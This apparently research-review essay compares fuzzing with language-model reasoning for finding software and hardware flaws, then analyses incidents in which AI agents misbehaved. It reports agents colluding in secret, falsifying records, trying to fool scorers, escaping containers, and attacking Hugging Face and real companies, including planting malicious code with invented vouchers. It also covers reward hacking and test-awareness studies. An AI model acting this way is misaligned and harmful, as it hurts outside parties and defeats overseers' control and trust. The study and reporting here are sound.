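*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes older flaws that an Anthropic model found, including one in FFmpeg, a library for processing video. FFmpeg counts the slices of each frame with a 32-bit number but records them in a 16-bit table, where 65,535 also means "no slice". Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so its slice numbers never reach 65,535. Anthropic says automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. If inputs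 with 1,000 and 2,000 slices run the same code, a fuzzer gets no signal that the second is closer to triggering the flaw, whereas a model that reads the code can see that the two number formats don't match.

Another flaw had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. It crashes the system only if a number is both below one limit and above a higher one. This is impossible in ordinary arithmetic, but the computer's fixed-size integers can wrap around and make both comparisons true. Anthropic ran its model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

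Carlini and colleagues withheld the details because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities they reported were still unpatched. They published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings, which will let outsiders check later that Anthropic had them at the time. Until then, readers largely have to trust Anthropic, which sells the model.

In *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026), Park and Yun gave their agents reports of old bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, as starting points. In one old bug, a V8 compiler stored a count in a field that was too small for it. An agent found the same mistake in another V8 compiler, where only a quite differently structured WebAssembly program would reveal it. A fuzzer that mutated the original JavaScript test would be very unlikely to produce such a program.

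The agents found 40 bugs in about a month, three of which others had already reported. None of Park and Yun's five research questions compares the agents with a fuzzer, so their claim that fuzzers would miss these bugs is based on how the bugs work. In a test of how much the old reports helped, the agents found nine bugs with the reports, across three runs costing about $1,000 each, and two without them. A good deal of the agents' success therefore came from earlier searches, some by fuzzers.

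### A contest with planted flaws

The final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, allows the closest comparison so far. In August 2025, systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours on software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, so language models could not simply remember them. Zhang, Park and colleagues (*SoK*, 2026) later ran ordinary fuzzers on the same programs, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each harness, and combined the results of three runs.

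| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Ordinary fuzzing found | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Only the teams' systems found | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The Java programs often required structured inputs such as XML, which random changes tend to break. The starting inputs for these programs were also worse, and several flaws slowed the program instead of crashing it. Of the 22 flaws that only the teams' systems found, 15 were in tasks where the system could see a recent change to the code. Two teams also had fuzzers that steer towards chosen code, but in these tasks the fuzzers found no flaws that the other teams missed. Zhang and colleagues therefore credit the language models, which could also produce inputs that satisfied a file format, a text pattern or a compression scheme.

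The models failed on two flaws that required several cryptographic steps in a row, because small mistakes added up. In a PDF library, the fuzzer kept hitting one easily triggered slowdown, which stopped it from reaching deeper flaws.

The count of 22 flaws overstates what reasoning can do alone, because every team also used fuzzing. The teams also had much larger budgets. Each could spend $135,000, though none spent it all and the money also had to cover repairing the flaws. The fuzzing comparison used 8,906 CPU-hours, which would cost about $450 at five cents an hour. The fuzzers did have one advantage, because they ran only on harnesses known to lead to a flaw, while the teams' systems had to search every harness. Many of the paper's authors had competed in the contest or organised it.

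The teams' systems also missed flaws that ordinary fuzzing found, mostly because of full disks, failed builds and similar problems. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three. According to its developers, *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), a later system that combines reasoning and fuzzing, found 36 of the 40 flaws in a benchmark from the final.

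*LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) compared fuzzing with tests written by a language model, giving each method three hours per software library. The model's tests covered more code in most of the libraries, especially those that need structured inputs. Fuzzing covered more in SQLite and the image library libpng, which contain much code for handling malformed inputs. According to the paper, reaching this code rarely exposed functional bugs.

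### Checks by the people who fix the bugs

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) supports part of Anthropic's account. The model found 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. According to Anthropic, this was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity. Some of the bugs were in code that researchers inside and outside Mozilla had fuzzed extensively.

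Mozilla had tried using earlier language models to find bugs by reading code, but they reported too many bugs that did not exist, much like a planner whose world model contains gaps that the real system lacks. The newer system writes a test for each suspected bug and runs it, using infrastructure that Mozilla had built for fuzzing. Fuzzing and other techniques that did not use the new system still found about 37 of the 423 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in April 2026.

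The lead developer of curl, a file-transfer program with over twenty billion installations, was less impressed. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a report he received that claimed five confirmed vulnerabilities in the program. His team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour described in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty other bugs, with few false alarms. The model had mainly read source code.

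Stenberg thought the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, but he said that AI tools in general find flaws far better than traditional code analysers. These tools had found new examples of familiar kinds of error, but no new kinds. In November 2026, another Anthropic service sent curl 45 reports of vulnerabilities, most with a way to reproduce the problem. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, his team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. The service was usually right that there was a bug, but it greatly overstated the severity.

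Mozilla's and curl's results may differ partly because other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl. Any method looks better when it is used after a different one. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws and that fuzzing and reasoning each find a random 60% of them. Whichever method goes second finds 24 flaws that the first missed. The flaws that reasoning found in these targets after a long history of fuzzing therefore show that it adds something, but not that it is the stronger method overall.

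### Faults in chips

The models in these studies could read the software's source code. Chip makers publish much less about their hardware, so a search often has to start without an adequate model of the chip. DDR4 memory, for example, contains secret mechanisms that are supposed to stop Rowhammer.

TRRespass, a fuzzer released in 2020, tries many patterns of memory access and records whether any bits flip. It flipped bits on 13 of 42 memory modules. Blacksmith, a fuzzer that Jattke and colleagues published in 2022, searched a wider range of patterns and flipped bits on all 40 modules they tested. Neither program had to represent how the modules' protection against bit flips worked. But people chose which features of the patterns to vary, and Blacksmith did better partly because its developers had thought about what the protection might miss.

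Another group took a more model-based route in 2021. They ran experiments to infer how the secret mechanisms chose which rows to protect, then designed access patterns that bypassed the protection on all 45 modules they studied. Both approaches exploited the same gap, but the second group did so only after building a model of the protection. The groups' success rates don't show which approach was more efficient, because they tested different modules and did not match their budgets.

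Fuzzing has also found faults in processors. In 2023, Tavis Ormandy of Google announced Zenbleed, a flaw in some AMD processors that could expose data from other programs. His fuzzer ran short random programs and used the processor's own event counters as feedback, much as an ordinary fuzzer uses coverage. It also ran a second version of each program that forced the processor to finish its work in order. The two versions should have given the same result, so any difference pointed to a fault. This method can find a fault without a description of it, as long as the tester has a rule that holds for correct hardware.

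Yet researchers found Spectre and the related Meltdown largely by reasoning from a rough public account of how processors run instructions ahead of time, and then confirmed their ideas with experiments. Reasoning can therefore find hardware faults, but these cases still fit the indifference argument, because the researchers first needed a model that included the mechanism behind the fault, whereas blind search could find faults that nobody had modelled.

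### Evolution with a language model inside

Some systems combine the methods by using a language model to propose variations in an evolutionary search. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which rewrote programs for graphics processors and reportedly made many of them 10 to 100 times faster. Language models proposed new versions of a program, an automatic test checked each version's output and measured its speed, and the models drew on the best versions in the next round.

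Outsiders soon found that one program listed as about 150 times faster was about three times slower. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the test, which let some programs avoid the check for correct answers.

The selection step was blind, but the language models that wrote the proposals had information about earlier programs and their results. Even so, a model could have written a faulty program by mistake, and selection would have kept it as readily as a deliberate cheat. If one proposal in 500 triggered an exploit by accident, 10,000 proposals would contain about twenty such programs, and selecting one would be enough.

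AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, also uses language models to change programs and an evaluator to choose among them. In a 2025 study of 67 mathematical problems, its developers and the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao reported that it sometimes exploited weaknesses in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. One weakness was that the evaluator checked a condition only at separate points when the condition had to hold everywhere.

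For example, suppose that a function must never be negative and that the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function

f(x) = −sin²(100πx)

is 0 at every one of these points, so it passes, but it falls to −1 halfway between them. A language model that knows some mathematics could design such a function on purpose. It could also propose a rapidly varying function for some other reason and let selection discover the benefit. The AlphaEvolve report is fairly credible on this point because the developers were describing a defect in their own results, but a high score does not reveal which of these routes produced it.

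Researchers could separate blind testing from reasoning by running the same search twice, once with the evaluator's code in the language model's prompt and once without it. In both runs, they would hide the scores and earlier winners so that the model could not learn exploits from them, and they would count the exploits in its proposals before selection. If seeing the code made exploits much more common, the model was probably using a gap it had recognized. If the rate stayed the same, the exploits more likely came from accident or a general habit, and selection would explain how they spread.

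### What a fair trial would look like

A fair trial would start both methods on software that neither had searched before. It would use flaws planted after the language model's training ended, because a model trained on a description of a flaw may reproduce that description instead of finding the flaw by reasoning. The trial would also need real flaws first made public after that date, since people who plant flaws may favour kinds that one method finds easily.

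Both methods should get the same budget, including the cost of experts who write harnesses and prompts. At five cents per CPU-hour, the $20,000 that Anthropic spent on OpenBSD would buy about 400,000 CPU-hours of fuzzing, far more than the 150 hours in the SQLite test. Extra hours may add little once a fuzzer has found the easy flaws, so the trial should record results at several budgets. The trial should also use a fuzzer suited to each target and let the operators tune it.

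The trial would need at least four groups: fuzzing alone, a language model that can only read the code, one that can also run tests, and a combination of reasoning and fuzzing. The second group would show how well prediction works without feedback from tests. Every group would need many runs, because the results of reasoning also vary by chance. When Park and Yun repeated successful searches with their most reliable setup, the agents found the same bug again in only 32 of 105 attempts. People with no stake in either method should confirm the flaws without being told which group found them. They should report each method's total and the number of flaws that both methods found.

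Hardware would need a separate trial, since the web text used to train language models already describes Rowhammer and Spectre. Engineers could build programmable chips with new faults and give each method the same access to them. Half of the language-model groups would receive documents that describe the mechanism behind the fault but not the fault itself, and the other half would receive only the ordinary manual. If the indifference argument is right in practice, a planner with only the ordinary manual should do no better than blind search until its own experiments reveal something the manual leaves out.

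## What agents do when they know their own environment

Nobody seems to have published a trial of this kind with chips, but researchers at Anthropic have run a related experiment with programming tests. They gave a language model documents about exploits and then trained it on tasks where those exploits worked. If planners fail to exploit gaps only because they don't know about them, such documents should make a model a much stronger exploiter.

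### Supplying the knowledge

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) continued training a pretrained language model on invented documents that explained ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the test program early so that it reports success. In another version, they put the information in the prompt. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training of Claude, which they had picked because the cheats worked on them.

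The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. In half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding them. When asked to help write code that detects cheating, it tried to weaken the code 12% of the time. When the training prompt instead told the model that cheating was acceptable, the cheating rate was still over 99%, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The other misbehaviour therefore depended less on the model's knowledge of exploits than on how it understood its own use of them.

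It is less clear how much the documents contributed to the cheating itself. They may simply reduce the search needed to find a rewarded action. In the simple policy-gradient example of the faulty sensor, a rewarded action takes about 110 updates to reach half of all choices if it starts at 1%, and about a million if it starts at one in a million. Documents that raise the starting rate could therefore produce far more cheating even if the model never predicted a test result and only repeated what had earned a reward.

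Researchers would need a control group of models trained on equally many documents about another subject to measure the effect of the knowledge. They could check whether the trained model uses the knowledge to plan by telling it that engineers had repaired the tests and seeing whether it stopped cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues focus on how cheating affects the rest of a model's behaviour.

Models don't always need such documents to find an exploit. Wu and Tang didn't tell their small models about overwriting tests, but it still became the models' main strategy early in training. A one-step exploit that resembles ordinary programming is easy to find by accident. Documents should help most with exploits that random behaviour almost never produces.

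### What models know about their situation

An agent can know many exploits and still misjudge which of them would work in its own environment. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The score was how often a model or person rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

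Some tests are much harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated assignments from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). None of the models tested could reliably tell transcripts of these assignments from real deployment data. How much a model knows about its test conditions therefore depends heavily on how well the testers have hidden them.

Both studies are about whether a model recognises a test. To exploit one, it would also need to know how the test computes the score, what its own machine records and what lies outside the sandbox, the closed environment where it runs its programs. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents left a long record of their attempts to find out.

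### OpenAI's agents and the imaginary check

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, the flag. The instructions ruled out other routes. By ExploitGym's own estimate, 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, and agents given those programs were the most likely to start looking for a way to cheat.

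According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

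Within hours of starting their main message board, the agents worked out how to compute the flag for any task. They could have submitted it for a perfect score, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent got it. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the computed flag, so that it wouldn't appear in their records.

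The agents then spent days trying to get past this imaginary check. Some tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier ones, while others tried to falsify the records of their actions or interfere with the scoring. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain falsified records of commands, all in small trials. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort. By 13 July, when the period that METR studied ended, the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scorer.

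The agents had a working exploit but didn't use it because their model of the test included a check that the test lacked. A blind search would have done better here, because any candidate that submitted a computed flag would have received full marks, and selection would have kept the behaviour.

The agents did aim at the scorer. METR tagged the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when agents were joining fastest. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for around 60. Some agents thought that part of the scorer might run at Hugging Face.

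These figures are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, assigned the tags, and METR had no time to check them in detail. OpenAI's technical report emphasizes solutions more and says that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host some. The two accounts are compatible, since most agents seem to have wanted both.

An early Fortune article (2026) suggested that the agents might not have considered their work cheating. METR's later reading of the transcripts makes this unlikely for many agents. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and METR found no case where an agent concluded that the attack was intended.

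#### Habit or planning

The agents may also have been repeating something that training had rewarded. OpenAI reports that the research model had trained while agents had an unintended message board and unintended internet access. In May, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. If such requests sometimes led to a better score, training would have strengthened the habit of making them.

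OpenAI then closed the gap, though not to test for habits. On 6 July, it replaced the server that the agents had used for messages and erased everything on it. By 8 July, agents in new runs had found another way to leave messages on the replacement. The agent that started the main board had first tested what it could write to the server. Hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it realised that other agents might see what it wrote and asked them for help.

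A habit tied to the old method would have failed on the new server. A general habit of looking for other agents could have carried over, but it wouldn't have been enough for the agent to know how to use the new server. Most likely, training supplied the inclination and the agent worked out the method.

#### Experiments on the environment

The agents also ran experiments on parts of the environment they didn't understand. The scorer was especially hard to study because it ran only after an agent had submitted its work and stopped. Some agents near the end of their budgets therefore left behind small programs that would report to the other agents when the scorer ran. One report included the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

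Such an experiment could make an agent fail its own task and did not benefit it. But suppose an agent has only a 5% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The group would then gain three expected passes for the 0.05 the agent gives up. METR found agents that reasoned roughly this way, some of them under heavy pressure from other agents.

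Other experiments went badly. The agents noticed that their containers (the isolated environments where their commands ran) sometimes restarted, and hoped to use this to erase records or replace the target programs. One agent tried to force a restart and never came back, and the others warned against trying it again. They blamed the restarts on a memory shortage until they found some that happened without one. Later, an agent used the interval between two earlier waves of restarts to predict another and persuaded others to hurry, but no wave came at the predicted time. The agents could investigate their own environment, but they often trusted a pattern too soon.

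### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

OpenAI's agents often recognised that they had left their assigned task, but some of Anthropic's models attacked real companies while believing they were still within theirs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

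In each test, Claude had to find a flag on another machine. The prompt said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude's model of the environment matched the prompt rather than the actual setup. It attacked systems outside the test because it believed that everything it could reach was part of the exercise.

The indifference argument doesn't rule this out, because Claude's options also differed in an effect its model did include. Breaking into a machine seemed to bring it closer to the flag, and the harm to a real company was a side effect. A planner can cross a gap it doesn't represent far more often than chance if the same actions lead to something it does predict and want. It still has no reason to prefer a real target to an equally promising simulated one.

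The three models involved responded differently once there were signs that their targets were real.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in two of them it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. It didn't stop in any of them for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Early on, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
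- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It later noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected with the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Mythos 5 had some reason to expect a simulation, since its prompt described the environment as one. An agent that is 99% sure it is in a simulation and sees something twenty times as likely on the real internet should still be about 83% sure. A second, independent clue of the same strength should bring it down to about 20%. But Mythos 5 treated weak clues as evidence for the simulation. It didn't recognise the genuine authorities that certified its connections, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment. People usually use a model after the period its training data covers, so the date was almost no evidence either way.

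After that, Mythos 5 interpreted everything it saw as consistent with its belief. When automated scanners began to install its package, it took them for scripted actors. The imaginary tribe described by Halpern and colleagues keeps its false belief in much the same way.

Anthropic suggests that more advanced models may respond better, since only the newest of the three stopped, but it warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. The company also has an interest in concluding that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. That conclusion fits Mythos 5 better than Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real.

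#### The British tests

The evidence from Britain is less clear about what the agents believed. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which seven models were deliberately given internet access. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

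In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented people who vouched for the code, and it planned when to post a supportive comment so that the comment would look independent. A human maintainer rejected the code. The institute's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, says the agent appears to have mistakenly believed the project was part of its task.

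This planning shows that the agent represented what the maintainer would believe, but not whether it thought the maintainer was real. Someone playing a detective game may also work out what a character knows in order to deceive them. AISI says its own analysis is still under way and the results so far are mixed.

A mistake in some of the prompts led agents to falsely believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks this belief pushed them toward more extreme methods, as the impossible tasks seem to have done at OpenAI. But agents in other runs behaved the same way despite having the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended, so the false belief can't fully explain the behavior.

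In a study run entirely in simulation, AISI has since found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In such attacks, an attacker tampers with software that others will install. The newer model may be less restrained or better at carrying out these attacks, and the difference in frequency alone doesn't show which.

All these agents were working on hacking exercises, which limits what the incidents reveal about other kinds of work. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that people asked the systems to hack, and they did. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers repeatedly chose unauthorised routes. Mitchell's point explains why the agents were looking for weaknesses, but not why some continued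 after recognising that a target was off limits.

### Software gaps and physical gaps

All these incidents involved gaps in software, in the set-up of a test or in people's trust. The agents used weak passwords, exposed credentials, programming errors and connections that the testers had left open. Some of OpenAI's agents broke out of their containers into the surrounding virtual machine, which is also software.

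As of early October 2026, there seems to be no public record of an AI agent deliberately exploiting a physical fault in the hardware it runs on. The evolved circuits did use unplanned physical effects in their own hardware, but blind search produced those circuits. Researchers have used language models to look for flaws in software that other people run, but that differs from an agent attacking the chips it runs on.

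The layout of current systems may be part of the reason. A language-model agent usually runs its commands in a sandbox on one machine, while the network that chooses those commands runs on graphics processors elsewhere. If the agent's program disturbed the memory chips in the sandbox's machine, it might damage other data there but wouldn't alter the network's calculations. To reach the network's processors, the agent would have to break into them through software or trigger a fault with the network's own computation. The agent has little control over that computation's memory accesses, even though it can choose the words they produce.

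The lack of reports is stronger evidence against deliberate attacks than against accidental or habitual ones. An agent that planned to disturb memory chips would probably write a program to do it, and the program would appear in its transcript. If selection had favoured a network whose calculations happened to flip a useful bit, the transcript would contain nothing unusual. Investigators also haven't examined everything. METR's study stopped at 13 July, but OpenAI's agents broke into more of the company's systems after that date.

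### Why an agent may leave a known gap alone

An agent that doesn't use a gap may still know about it. Let p be the agent's estimate of the chance that an exploit works, B the benefit if it does, C the expected cost of trying and A the value of the best alternative. A planner should use the exploit only if

pB − C > A

Anything that lowers the left side or raises the right can make it leave the gap alone.

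One of OpenAI's agents weighed a plan to interfere with the scorer in this way. It was over 90% confident that the group could compute the right flag. It thought that interfering would help in fewer than 5% of cases and that the risk of ruining its submission was perhaps more than 20%. On those figures, if nothing else went wrong, the agent would pass about 95% of the time without interfering and at most about 80% of the time if it interfered. It dropped the plan and removed the program it had prepared.

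The forced restarts were too unreliable. The agents knew that restarts happened and badly wanted to control them, but they became much more cautious after the first volunteer disappeared. If they had known a method that worked every time, the same goal would have given them reason to use it.

The availability of easier routes also affects what agents do. According to Anthropic, its models used basic techniques and found no complex vulnerabilities, because simple weaknesses were enough. AISI's agents already had internet access, and none tried to break out of the sandbox. OpenAI's agents had no internet access and exploited a previously unknown flaw to get it. The tests differed in many other ways, but these results are what we would expect from agents that compare routes by difficulty. Peter Gutmann's argument that attackers have easier options than Rowhammer should apply to such agents until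 someone closes those options.

An agent may also decline to exploit a gap because of its values. It may predict that an exploit would work and still give the result a low utility, because the exploit would hurt someone or break a rule. One of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face after recognising it as malicious. Another, which had access to an email account, asked the group whether to email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A third agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the agent with the email account didn't send the request.

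But such objections rarely changed what the agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". METR found only three to six cases where an agent considered alerting people, and none where an agent tried to do so.

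An agent that rejects an exploit and one that has never thought of it both leave the gap unused, so restraint and ignorance can be hard to tell apart. Experimenters could separate them by telling some agents that any method is allowed, without mentioning the gap. This permission should make an agent that was holding back on principle more likely to use the exploit, while an agent that doesn't represent the gap would still have no reason to choose it. The exploit would have to be easy and reliable, so that difficulty or risk of failure didn't deter the agents that knew about it.
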